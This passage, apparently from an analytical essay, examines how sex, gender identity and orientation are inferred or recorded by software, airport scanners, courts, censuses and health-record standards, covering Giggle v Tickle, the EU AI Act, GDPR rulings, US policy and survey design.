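The software's answer was not surprising, since the commercial classifiers in the 2019 hashtag study labelled most trans women female. The answer matched Tickle's gender and her birth certificate, but only because of how she looked. Grover also judged by appearance, though she took "female" in the app's rules to mean female at birth, which a selfie doesn't show. Her check could have let in a trans woman who looked cisgender to her and kept out Ana, the masculine woman in the earlier example. The case was about Grover's decision,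 because the software had let Tickle in.

Australia's Sex Discrimination Act distinguishes direct discrimination, which is treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, which is imposing a condition that disadvantages people who have that characteristic. Bromwich rejected the direct claim because Grover had probably decided quickly, without knowing that Tickle was transgender. He upheld the indirect claim because users in effect had to look like cisgender women, and he awarded Tickle A$10,000.

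Both sides appealed. On 15 May 2026, in *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle*, three judges of the Federal Court of Australia found that blocking Tickle and refusing to let her back in were both acts of direct discrimination. They raised the award to A$20,000, partly because of how Grover had treated Tickle during the case.

The judges relied on a merged label. The Act defines "gender identity" to include gender-related appearance as well as a person's own sense of gender, so it combines gender identity with gender expression. This is useful in a discrimination law because people who discriminate often act on what they see. If Tickle had needed to prove that Grover knew her identity, Grover could have avoided liability by saying she didn't recognise it. Equality Australia, an advocacy group that intervened in the case, says in its *Giggle v Tickle case summary* (2026) that the definition also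 protects cisgender people such as masculine lesbians.

The judges also had to decide whom to compare Tickle with. Grover proposed a cisgender man. She would have blocked him too, so by that comparison she had treated Tickle no worse. The judges chose a cisgender woman because comparing Tickle with a man would repeat the discrimination she complained of. Each comparison assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether Tickle should count as a woman.

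Grover's other main defence was that the Act allows special measures to achieve equality between men and women. The judges held that a measure favouring women over men doesn't excuse discrimination on another ground, such as gender identity. Law and Religion Australia's *Routine name check of transgender person unlawful* (2026) argues instead that Parliament meant the defence to cover every ground, and that the judges admitted their reading was not the most natural one.

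On 10 September 2026 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal. It saw "no reason to doubt" the lower court's reading of the special measures section, according to the statement quoted in *High Court rejects Sall Grover appeal in long-running gender case* (Watson, 2026). The refusal ends the case but is not a binding precedent, and it doesn't address what "sex" means in the Act. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court held that "sex" in Britain's Equality Act means biological sex.

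Grover argues in IBTimes UK's *Female-Only App Founder Launches New Court Fight After Trans Inclusion Ruling* that the ruling disregards biology and undermines women's hard-won access to single-sex spaces. Equality Australia replies that trans women, like all women, deserve to live safely and take part fully in society. *High Court Rejects Sall Grover's Final Appeal In Giggle v Tickle* (Nieuwoudt, 2026) also quotes Lyle Shelton of the Family First party, who opposes the outcome but points out that courts interpret the laws politicians give them. The ruling is narrower than either side's reaction suggests, because Grover did not rely on the Act's exemptions for some single-sex services, sports and religious bodies. The judges therefore didn't decide how those exemptions apply to trans people.

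### The pink and blue buttons

Body scanners at American airports acted on a person's guess, whereas Giggle used a machine's guess that a person then checked. Before each scan, an officer of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) pressed a button for male or female "based on the TSA officer's assessment of how you present yourself", according to TSA's *Transgender/Non-Binary/Gender Nonconforming*.

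The software then looked for anything that didn't belong on a body of that sex. It could treat a penis as a hidden object if the officer had pressed the pink button for female, and breasts could set off the alarm if the officer had pressed the blue button for male. The screen highlighted the suspicious area on an outline of a body but didn't show what the scanner had found, so an officer had to pat the passenger down.

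The officer was inferring sex characteristics from gender expression. For Bea, the trans woman in the earlier example, the pink button could set off a groin alarm, and the blue one could set off a chest alarm if hormones had given her breasts. Several cisgender women told ProPublica, which investigated the scanners in 2019, that officers had scanned them as male, apparently because of short hair or baggy clothes. One officer said she would "flip a coin" in her head, press a button, then point at the screen and ask, "Did I scan you right?"

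The consequences could be much worse than a pat-down. In 2017 a trans woman named Olivia lowered her skirt and underwear in a private room in Fort Lauderdale before officers let her go to her gate. TSA filed her complaint under "sex/gender/gender identity – not transgender". That category contained 15 per cent of the civil rights complaints from January 2016 to April 2019, compared with 5 per cent, or 298 complaints, in the category for transgender screening. TSA couldn't say how many complaints in the larger category resembled Olivia's, so its count of transgender complaints was too low by an unknown amount.

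TSA eventually solved the button problem with new scanner software that removed the buttons. TSA (2022) announced $18.6 million in funding for the software, and by June 2023 the agency had installed it at about 340 airports, according to *Aviation Security*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. TSA reported that about 27 per cent of passengers at some 20 airports received a pat-down with the new software, compared with about 52 per cent in an earlier year. TSA also says the software halved false alarms.

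These figures cover all passengers, so they don't show how much transgender passengers benefited. GAO had already found that TSA collected no data on which passengers its officers referred for additional screening. TSA could compare alarm rates among transgender and other volunteers. Asking everyone at a checkpoint whether they are transgender would be a bad way to collect this data.

### What the EU bans

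Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) of the European Union's AI Act has banned biometric categorisation systems that use data such as people's faces to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Sex and gender are not on the list. The article would therefore stop a company from selling software that labels faces "gay" or "straight", but not from selling Giggle's entrance check. Sharma (2024) reports in *To Be, Or Not To Be?* that campaigners had also asked for a ban on predicting gender.

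The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 give the example of a banned system that guesses social media users' sexual orientation from their photographs and uses the guess to choose advertisements. The ban doesn't cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. Developers can use this exception to check whether a dataset represents different groups fairly.

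The Act treats biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected" attributes as high-risk where it doesn't ban it, which brings duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. It is unclear whether this includes every gender classifier. Sex is a protected characteristic in EU equality law, but the Act's preamble refers to a list of sensitive data in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and that list includes neither sex nor gender. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for this kind of system.

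### When a gender label reveals orientation

Someone could try to get around the ban by using a gender classifier as a proxy for orientation. Suppose a classifier labels 20 per cent of gay men and 10 per cent of straight men "female". Among 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, it would give that label to 14 gay men and 93 straight men. Only 13 per cent of the men labelled "female" would be gay, but that is nearly twice the 7 per cent among all the men.

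Anyone who used the classifier to find gay men would probably break the law, whatever the product was called. The ban covers using a system as well as selling it, and it applies however inaccurate the system is. The vendor might not be liable if it had sold the software only for counting shoppers.

The law is harder to apply when nobody sets out to infer orientation. An advertising program might learn that men with high "female" scores often click on advertisements for gay bars, and then show them more of these advertisements. Its database would have no field for orientation, but other people who saw a man's screen might infer that he was gay. The advertiser could say that the program predicts clicks, while a regulator could say that it sorts men by a stand-in for orientation. The wording of Article 5(1)(g) fits the regulator's description well and the advertiser's badly, so the outcome may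 depend on which one a court accepts.

Gender labels can also reveal orientation without relying on a stereotype. If software labels both spouses in a wedding photograph "male", a viewer can infer that they are probably not straight. Data protection law may cover such labels. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled in a Lithuanian case (C-184/20) that publishing the name of an official's partner can indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation, and that such information counts as sensitive data. The same reasoning could apply to gender labels attached to a couple.

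### Titles, old names and registers

In two 2025 rulings, the Court of Justice applied the GDPR to fields that people or officials fill in. One of them, *Mousse* (C-394/23), decided on 9 January, concerned the French rail company SNCF Connect, which made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" to buy a ticket online so that it could address them in the customary way. The court held that a company may collect only the data it needs, and that selling a train ticket doesn't require a title, because the company can use a greeting that suits everyone.

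SNCF Connect also argued that some night trains have compartments reserved for one gender. The judges answered that this could justify asking passengers on those trains for their titles, but not every customer. The company could still try to rely on a "legitimate interest" in knowing titles, but it would have to tell customers what the interest was, show that the data were strictly necessary, and take account of the risk of discrimination based on gender identity.

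A form can reveal someone's gender history even if it never mentions gender. Law and Religion Australia describes a health worker in New South Wales who applied for an internal transfer and had to list any previous names. The worker's former names were typically female and the current ones typically male, and the person asking was due to sit on the interview panel. In September 2026 a tribunal found indirect discrimination and awarded A$35,000. According to the blog, this decision was also wrong, but the tribunal did not make it unlawful merely to call a trans person by a former name.

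*Deldits* (C-247/23), decided on 13 March 2025, was about correcting a field rather than removing it. Hungary had granted asylum to an Iranian trans man because of his gender identity, then registered him as female. When he asked for a correction, the authorities refused because he hadn't proved that he'd had surgery.

The judges held that whether a record is accurate depends on why the authority collected it. If the purpose was to identify the man, the field would seem to refer to the gender he lives in, not the one assigned to him at birth. Hungary could ask for reasonable evidence of his gender identity but could not demand proof of surgery. It also could not refuse to correct the record on the ground that Hungarian law had no procedure for recognising a change of gender.

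Under the ruling, officials can interpret an ambiguous "sex or gender" field by asking what they use it for. The ruling doesn't make sex assigned at birth false or forbid every record of it. For example, a hospital that needs to know whether a patient has a uterus has a different purpose from an asylum office checking someone's identity.

### The American definition

On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14168, which defines sex for federal purposes as an "immutable biological classification as either male or female". The order defines a female as a person who belongs, at conception, to the sex that produces the large reproductive cell, and a male as a person who belongs, at conception, to the sex that produces the small reproductive cell. It tells agencies to use "sex" instead of "gender", to offer only those two options on forms, and to stop asking about gender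 identity.

The order's stated aims are to protect women's single-sex spaces and keep official language accurate. The concern about accuracy is reasonable, because a field that mixes sex with gender identity measures neither well. But the order discards gender identity instead of having it recorded separately, so an agency that follows it can't find out whether transgender people have worse health or more trouble at checkpoints.

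The definition is also hard to apply. An embryo produces no reproductive cells at conception, some intersex people never produce any, and officials don't examine travellers' cells. In practice, they have to rely on birth records or other documents, so they record sex assigned at birth and report it as a biological fact about conception. The two agree for most people and are most likely to differ for intersex people, whom the order doesn't mention.

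Federal data fields changed quickly, and not always in the same direction. According to *Security Policy Alert*, from the American Association of Airport Executives (AAAE), TSA first restricted a field for applicants undergoing background checks to "Sex (M or F)". In October 2025, it changed the heading to "Sex" and allowed "U" in some circumstances, such as when an applicant's documents didn't state a sex. The "U" means that the documents lack this information, but someone who later found it in a database could easily mistake it for a third sex.

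That same month, *Airlines now Only Allowed to use Male and Female Markers* (McCormac, 2025) reported that airlines could no longer use "X". But the State Department had issued passports marked "X", and *US State Department reverses plan to invalidate trans passports* (Wells) reports that the department has confirmed existing passports remain valid until they expire. An airline may therefore have to enter "M" or "F" for a passenger whose valid passport is marked "X".

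Because of the order, TSA also withdrew its 2021 policy on transgender officers, and a spokesperson confirmed that they may no longer pat down passengers, according to View from the Wing's *New Trump Administration Policy Bars Trans TSA Screeners From Patting Down Passengers*. TSA now requires male officers to search male passengers and female officers to search female passengers. A trans woman who applied to be a TSA officer in 2023 is suing. Her *Mittereder v. Mullin et al Amended Complaint* (2026) distinguishes gender, as socially constructed, from sex designations based on anatomy and physiology.

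American courts have reached different conclusions. In July 2025 a federal judge in Washington ruled that agencies acted unlawfully when they took down health web pages and datasets to comply with the order. A federal judge in Massachusetts blocked a policy that required new passports to show the holder's sex at birth, but in November 2025 the Supreme Court let the government enforce it while the lawsuit continued. The majority wrote that the government was "merely attesting to a historical fact", as it does when it prints a country of birth. The three dissenting justices stressed the harm to transgender travellers, whose passports could expose them to harassment.

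The Supreme Court majority treated the field as a record of the past, while the European judges in *Deldits* asked what officials would use it for. An "F" on a bearded trans man's passport may accurately record what someone wrote when he was born, but it will make it harder for a border guard to identify him. However, the two courts were applying different laws, and the Supreme Court's order was temporary.

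### "Impossible AI"

Sharma proposes that regulators instead start by asking whether such tools can work at all. Sharma calls a system "impossible AI" if no AI could ever perform its task, such as detecting criminality or sexual orientation from a face. On this view, a regulator who demands that a sexuality detector be equally accurate for all races concedes too much, because the demand implies that a fair version could exist. Sharma also warns against "criti-hype", criticism that makes a product sound more powerful than it is.

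The argument that the task is impossible works well for criminality, which a face could not display, but less well for sexual orientation. Leuner's classifiers did better than chance on new dating photographs, so a vendor could present a test result and say that the task is difficult, not impossible. Gender classifiers raise the same problem, since they are right about most people.

Regulators could avoid this dispute by separating the question of whether the software works from the question of whether it should be used. If a company says that its software reads sexual orientation from a face, regulators can require evidence that it measures orientation rather than make-up or camera angles. The objection to a government using the software on its citizens doesn't depend on that evidence, because an accurate detector could do more harm than a useless one. The EU ban applies whether or not the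 software works. Sharma found that, as of 2024, no major federal policy in the United States addressed gender or sexuality prediction. Sharma doesn't argue that every form of impossible AI should be illegal.

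## Collecting and labelling the variables separately

An organisation that needs to know both sex and gender can ask about each separately instead of guessing one from the other. In 2022 the National Academies recommended this two-question approach to the US National Institutes of Health.

1. "What sex were you assigned at birth, on your original birth certificate?" The options are female and male.
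2. "What is your current gender?" The options are female, male, transgender and "I use a different term", with a space to write it. American Indian and Alaska Native respondents can also choose Two-Spirit.

People can answer "don't know" or "prefer not to answer" to either question. Intersex status and sexual orientation each have their own item. Healthcare IT News' *NIH-funded study offers recommendations for measuring gender and sexual orientation* quotes the panel's advice to use "a stand-alone measure" for intersex status. The orientation item asks people which term best represents how they think of themselves. The three women in the earlier example, who all got the label "atypical", would have three different records.

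| Question | Ana | Bea | Carla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex assigned at birth | Female | Male | Female |
| Current gender | Female | Female | Female |
| Intersex | Yes | No | No |
| Sexual orientation | Straight | Straight | Lesbian |

Ana's masculine appearance isn't in the table. Measuring gender expression usually takes a longer set of questions, so the panel left it out.

### How well two questions work

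A single question such as "Are you male, female or transgender?" would miss Bea if she ticked "female", as many trans people would. One national survey asked about birth sex and gender separately and offered "transgender" as a gender. About half the trans respondents chose "male" or "female" instead, and could be identified as trans only from their answer about birth sex. In a clinic, the recorded proportions of trans men and trans women nearly doubled when staff used two questions instead of one.

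Few people object to the questions. In large US surveys, about 1 per cent of respondents skip each one, far fewer than skip questions about income. In a trial at several Midwestern clinics, 3 per cent of middle-aged and older patients were uncomfortable with questions on orientation and gender identity, the same share as for other questions.

Answers are also stable. In the General Social Survey, 99.4 per cent of people gave the same answer about birth sex in 2018 and 2020, and 98.7 per cent did so about gender. This shows that the gender question works for cisgender people, but it is very little evidence of how the question works for anyone else. Only about 0.7 per cent of the 2020 respondents were trans, so stability could still have been above 99 per cent if every one of them had changed their answer.

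With this method, one wrong tick in either question records a cisgender person as transgender. Some surveys therefore ask people whose two answers differ to confirm them, but this gives trans people extra work and misses those whose wrong tick made them look cisgender. Filling in missing answers can cause a similar error. The US Census Bureau fills in missing birth sex in its Household Pulse Survey, and if it fills in "male" for a cisgender woman who skipped the question, she is recorded as a trans woman. Analysts have to remove the filled-in answers before they count anyone.

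The wording isn't ideal either. The form lists "transgender" and "female" as alternatives, although Bea is both. The panel wanted precise terms, but it used the sex words "female" and "male" as answers to the gender question. It did so because most existing surveys did and nobody had published a direct comparison with "woman" and "man". Most of the evidence comes from English-speaking American adults.

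### The 2021 census of England and Wales

Before any results were available, the National Academies described the 2021 census of England and Wales as another two-question approach. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) asked people their sex and, later in the form, "Is the gender you identify with the same as your sex registered at birth?" People could tick "Yes", or tick "No" and write in their gender identity. The second question was voluntary and only for people aged 16 and over.

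ONS's *Gender identity, England and Wales* (2023) reported that 262,000 people, or 0.54 per cent, answered "No". Newham and Brent, two London boroughs where many people speak English as a second language, had the highest rates. The sociologist Michael Biggs found this implausible. His *Counting transgender people in Britain* notes that the results also contradict data on referrals to gender clinics and signatures to a pro-transgender petition.

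Scotland's 2022 census asked "Do you consider yourself to be trans, or have a trans history?", defined "trans" on the form and gave examples. ONS (2025) compared the two censuses.

| Main language | Trans, England and Wales | Trans, Scotland | "Uncertain" share of trans answers, England and Wales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English (or Welsh in Wales) | 0.42% | 0.43% | 60% |
| Another language, speaks English well | 1.48% | 0.65% | 87% |
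| Another language, speaks little or no English | 2.24% | 0.47% | 90% |

The two questions gave nearly the same result for people whose main language was English and very different results for everyone else. Someone could misread the English version because it never uses the word "trans", it asks the reader to compare two abstract things, and the usual answer is "Yes". A man who thought it asked whether he had changed sex would tick "No".

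"Uncertain" in the table means that the person ticked "No" and either left the box blank or wrote a gender that matched their answer to the sex question. If someone ticked "male" for sex, then "No", then wrote "man", ONS counted that person as a trans man. He may have been a cisgender man who misread the question, or a trans man who ticked "male" for sex because that is how he lives. The form can't distinguish the two because people interpreted "sex" differently. *Trans people, data users & the sex question guidance* (2021) recalls that ONS had encouraged this in 2011, when it told trans people to choose the answer they identified with "irrespective of the details recorded on your birth certificate". ONS linked some of the 2021 answers to birth registrations and confirmed that it had wrongly recorded some people as trans, but couldn't say how many.

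Campaigners have claimed a larger error than the evidence supports. In *The ONS should admit its gender-identity question failed*, Sex Matters points out that only 3,335 of about 48,000 people counted as trans men used a phrase such as "transgender man". But a person who ticked "female" for sex and wrote "man" had answered clearly without such a phrase. The problem is still serious, because when ONS took the sex answer into account, it was uncertain about 63 per cent of the people it had counted as trans men and trans women.

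When ONS tested its question before the census, 5 per cent of people skipped a version containing the word "transgender" and 1 per cent skipped one without it. Fewer people also found the wording with "transgender" acceptable. ONS chose the version without it. In the censuses themselves, 6.00 per cent of people skipped the question in England and Wales and 5.92 per cent did in Scotland, so avoiding the word seems to have done almost nothing to reduce skipping.

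### Why a few mistakes matter so much

Suppose that 500 of 100,000 adults (0.5 per cent) are trans, and that 0.5 per cent of all 100,000 misread the question and give the opposite answer.

| | Recorded as trans | Recorded as not trans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trans people (500) | 497.5 | 2.5 |
| Everyone else (99,500) | 497.5 | 99,002.5 |
| Total | 995 | 99,005 |

The question works for 99.5 per cent of people, yet half of those it records as trans are not. In general, if *p* is the true share of trans people and *e* the share of people who misread the question, the recorded share is

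*q* = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*

When *e* equals *p*, half the recorded group is there by mistake, however small both numbers are. The real misreading rate must have been below 0.5 per cent, because the census recorded only 0.54 per cent of adults as trans. If every uncertain answer was wrong, about 0.17 per cent of adults were trans and about 0.37 per cent had misread the question. The ONS expects that some uncertain answers were genuine, and says it has too little evidence to offer a corrected figure.

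Misreadings of the question distort comparisons between places more than they distort the national total. If 0.5 per cent of people are trans in each of two boroughs, but 0.1 per cent misread the question in one and 1 per cent in the other, the recorded rates will be about 0.6 and 1.5 per cent. The second borough would appear to have two and a half times the proportion of trans people only because more of its residents misread the question. Such errors can also reverse a finding. The census for England and Wales showed trans people as more likely than others to have no qualifications, while Scotland's census showed the opposite.

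In September 2024, after the Scottish results came out, ONS asked the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) to remove the estimates' accreditation and reclassify them as "official statistics in development". OSR's *Review of statistics on gender identity* (2024) agreed. It criticised ONS for defending the numbers instead of explaining their uncertainty, but found no evidence for the accusation that interest groups had captured ONS. It also judged that a national figure of about 1 in 200 was unlikely to be materially misleading, since other sources gave similar figures. ONS now advises against using the census to count trans men, trans women or non-binary people separately. It still trusts some patterns because they would remain under any plausible rate of error. One is the higher share of trans people among those who are lesbian, gay, bisexual or of another minority orientation (5.78 per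 cent, compared with 0.32 per cent of straight people).

### Sex or gender by default

Alice Sullivan, a sociologist at University College London, and Biggs raised problems with the census figures in January 2023. The British government later asked Sullivan to review how public bodies collect data on sex and gender. In her review, published in March 2025, she recommended that they record biological sex by default and ask about gender identity separately where they need it. Sullivan objected to questions that combine the two, and to using the word "gender" in survey questions because people understand it in different ways. She also recommended that the National Health Service stop giving patients who change gender a new number and a new sex marker, because the old information gets lost and patients can miss screening.

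The National Academies also reject questions that combine sex and gender, but they would make gender the default and never ask for sex assigned at birth on its own. The main reason, according to a 2022 brief from the American advocacy group Movement Advancement Project, is that gender is usually more relevant to discrimination and other life experiences. Critics of the Sullivan review also worry about disclosure. The British trans advocacy group TransActual argued that a birth-sex marker would reveal patients' history to every clinician they saw and deter some from seeking care. Albert and Delano had already disputed the medical argument in 2022, arguing that sex assigned at birth has never captured medically relevant facts especially well.

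The choice between sex and gender should depend on what a table is for, because using either as the default would get some tables wrong. Suppose police record 10,000 male and 100 female offenders for some crime. If they switch from recording sex to recording gender, and 0.5 per cent of the males are trans women, 50 people move into the female count, which rises by half. Sullivan is right that this effect, also seen in the census example, can badly distort a statistic about a small group of women. Now suppose an employer underpays everyone it regards as a woman, including Bea. A table by birth sex counts her low pay among the men's and makes the pay gap look smaller than it is.

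When a form has room for both questions, the dispute over the default largely disappears, but the disclosure problem remains. For most large totals, it hardly matters which variable a statistician uses, as long as the column heading names it. The heading also has to match what respondents were told. For Women Scotland's *Scotland's Census 2031* complains that Scotland's compulsory question "What is your sex?" let people answer by gender identity. The group calls the result worthless to many women. That is an exaggeration, since the two answers differ for well under 1 per cent of people, but the question does merge sex and gender.

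The government has not settled the matter. According to Parallel Parliament's *Gender* (2026), a member of parliament asked in February 2026 how the ONS would follow the recommendation that "sex should be the default target of any sex question", and the minister referred the question to the statistics authority.

### Gender Harmony's five fields

Hospitals need more than two answers, because a patient's body can change without their birth certificate changing. HL7, which writes the main standards for exchanging health records, published the Gender Harmony model in 2021. It replaces the single "sex" field with five fields.

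| Field | What it records | Bea's record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender identity | The patient's own sense of gender | Woman |
| Sex parameter for clinical use | Which sex-specific settings or normal ranges to apply in a given test or treatment | Female-typical, for haemoglobin |
| Recorded sex or gender | What a particular document or system says, with its source and date | "M" on the original birth certificate, "F" on the current passport |
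| Name to use | What staff should call the patient | Bea |
| Pronouns | How staff should refer to the patient | She |

Unlike the other variables, the sex parameter belongs to a clinical purpose more than to a person, so the same patient can have different values for different tests. The possible values are female-typical, male-typical, unknown and "specified", which refers the reader to an attached note. For the blood test described earlier, Bea's doctor would send "female-typical" with the sample so that the laboratory's software wouldn't wrongly flag her as anaemic.

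That value would be wrong for deciding whether to check her prostate. A list of the organs a patient has, which Albert and Delano call an organ inventory, is a better guide. It would also stop a hospital from inviting a cisgender woman for a cervical smear after surgeons had removed her cervix.

Two documents can record a person's sex or gender differently without either being wrong. The "Recorded sex or gender" field keeps both entries and their sources. A hospital can also use it to store an old, unexplained "F" without claiming to know what it meant.

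The Gender Harmony model depends on staff filling in its fields. A busy clinic may copy the old sex field into the sex parameter for every patient, which would repeat the old error under a more precise name. The model also adds its five fields to a basic HL7 patient record that still has one administrative field called "gender", with the values male, female, other and unknown. A researcher who receives only that field gains nothing from the additions, and "other" is a catch-all category. The model has no field for sexual orientation, which hospitals record elsewhere, if at all.

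### Labels for AI datasets

People who label photographs often can't ask the people in them anything, but they can at least name what they measured. If three annotators looked at a face and chose "woman" or "man", the column should be called something like "perceived gender expression, by annotators", with a note on what the annotators saw and which answers they could give. The dataset should also keep all three answers, because if two annotators chose "woman" and one chose "man", a majority label would hide the disagreement.

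Someone who copies an accurately named column may shorten the heading to "gender". An accurate name also doesn't make a label worth having. "Perceived sexual orientation, by annotators" would be an accurate heading, but the guesses under it would be barely better than chance.

If the people in the data can be asked, self-report is better. It costs more and can still contain errors, as the census shows. A developer who used the census as ground truth would be scoring a model against thousands of answers from people who misread the question.

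Annotators should also be able to abstain, and the dataset should record why a value is missing. "Nobody asked", "declined to say", "can't tell from the picture" and "none of these" mean different things. If all four are recorded as "unknown", that label becomes a new residual class, which a model may learn to predict as though it were a kind of person.

Sometimes the best choice is to collect nothing, as in the French train ticket case or when Google and Microsoft withdrew their gender labels.

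### *Fairness through Feedback*

The 2025 proposal *Fairness through Feedback* keeps the gender classifier but gives people the last word. It works in four steps.

1. The software analyses a photograph of the user's face and displays a label, "man" or "woman".
2. The user has five seconds to type "man", "woman" or "non-binary", or to leave the box blank if the label is right.
3. If the user types one of those three answers, it replaces the software's label.
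4. If the user types nothing, or anything else, the software's label stands.

Users can also choose to donate their photographs and corrections for retraining. The classifier learned from photographs labelled male and female, and the researchers state that they renamed those labels "man" and "woman". It can't return "non-binary" until enough people have supplied that answer. The researchers have built a prototype but report no trial with users.

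The paper would allow such tools only where the label doesn't decide who gets a service or benefit. This condition rules out Giggle's entrance check and Berlin's discounted tickets, and it removes most reasons to lie. A clothing shop would still be allowed to use such a tool to send customers to the men's or women's section.

The shop could simply ask its customers, an objection the paper itself raises. The paper accepts that the feedback step makes the tool slower and less automatic, but considers this worthwhile for the sake of fairness. This answers someone who wants the classifier to run without interruption, but not someone who would drop it, because a customer who can correct a label can just as easily choose one. Asking first would be cheaper and would misgender nobody. The photograph adds something only for a developer who wants training data.

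The software treats no response as agreement, so it will keep a wrong label for anyone who is slow, distracted or using a screen reader. If someone types "agender", which isn't on the list, the software uses its own guess. The form also gives people who reject every label no way to say so, and the paper sets them aside.

Feedback also leaves most of the correcting to the people the software misclassifies most often. With the commercial services tested in 2019, people posting under #transman would have had to correct the label far more often than those posting under #woman, and non-binary people would have had to correct it every time. The paper acknowledges that this burden may itself be unjust but leaves the question for later work. Feedback is still better than a label nobody can change, and a company that insists on keeping its classifier should add it, with no time limit and an option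 to decline.

### Exposure and missing data

Separate fields can expose people when a vague one wouldn't. If a firm's accounts department has one trans woman, a table of staff by department, birth sex and gender identifies her to her colleagues even without a name. The National Academies warn that the birth-sex question may not suit employers, because medical privacy law doesn't cover their files. For such cases they point to New Zealand's alternative, which asks people their gender and then whether they consider themselves transgender. This reveals less than recording birth sex, but it misses people with a trans history who don't call themselves transgender.

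Precise fields can also make a person's first answer permanent. BH, the Navajo teacher whose answers changed as she got to know her interviewer, would have had a different record in different years. Asking for "current" gender, dating the answer and letting people change it would help, but adding categories would not if the first answer still became permanent.

The case for collecting the data anyway is that discrimination is hard to prove without it. The ONS added its question partly to support duties under Britain's equality law. Australia's census first asked about gender and sexual orientation in August 2026, in two optional questions (Mcguirk, 2026, *Australia adds optional gender identity and sexual orientation questions to census*). The government had dropped the questions two years earlier as "divisive", then changed its mind. Neither question covers intersex people, so the figures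 won't show any disadvantage they face.

But a single organisation's data may prove very little. Suppose an employer hires 10 per cent of applicants and rejects all 20 trans people who apply. That would happen about 12 per cent of the time even if the employer treated everyone alike (0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.12). If ten such employers pool their figures and all 200 trans applicants were rejected, the chance of that happening under equal treatment is less than one in a billion. The employers don't need to keep the answers in their own personnel files. Applicants can send a separate form to an outside body that combines the results and publishes only totals, so the data can show discrimination without any manager learning who is trans.
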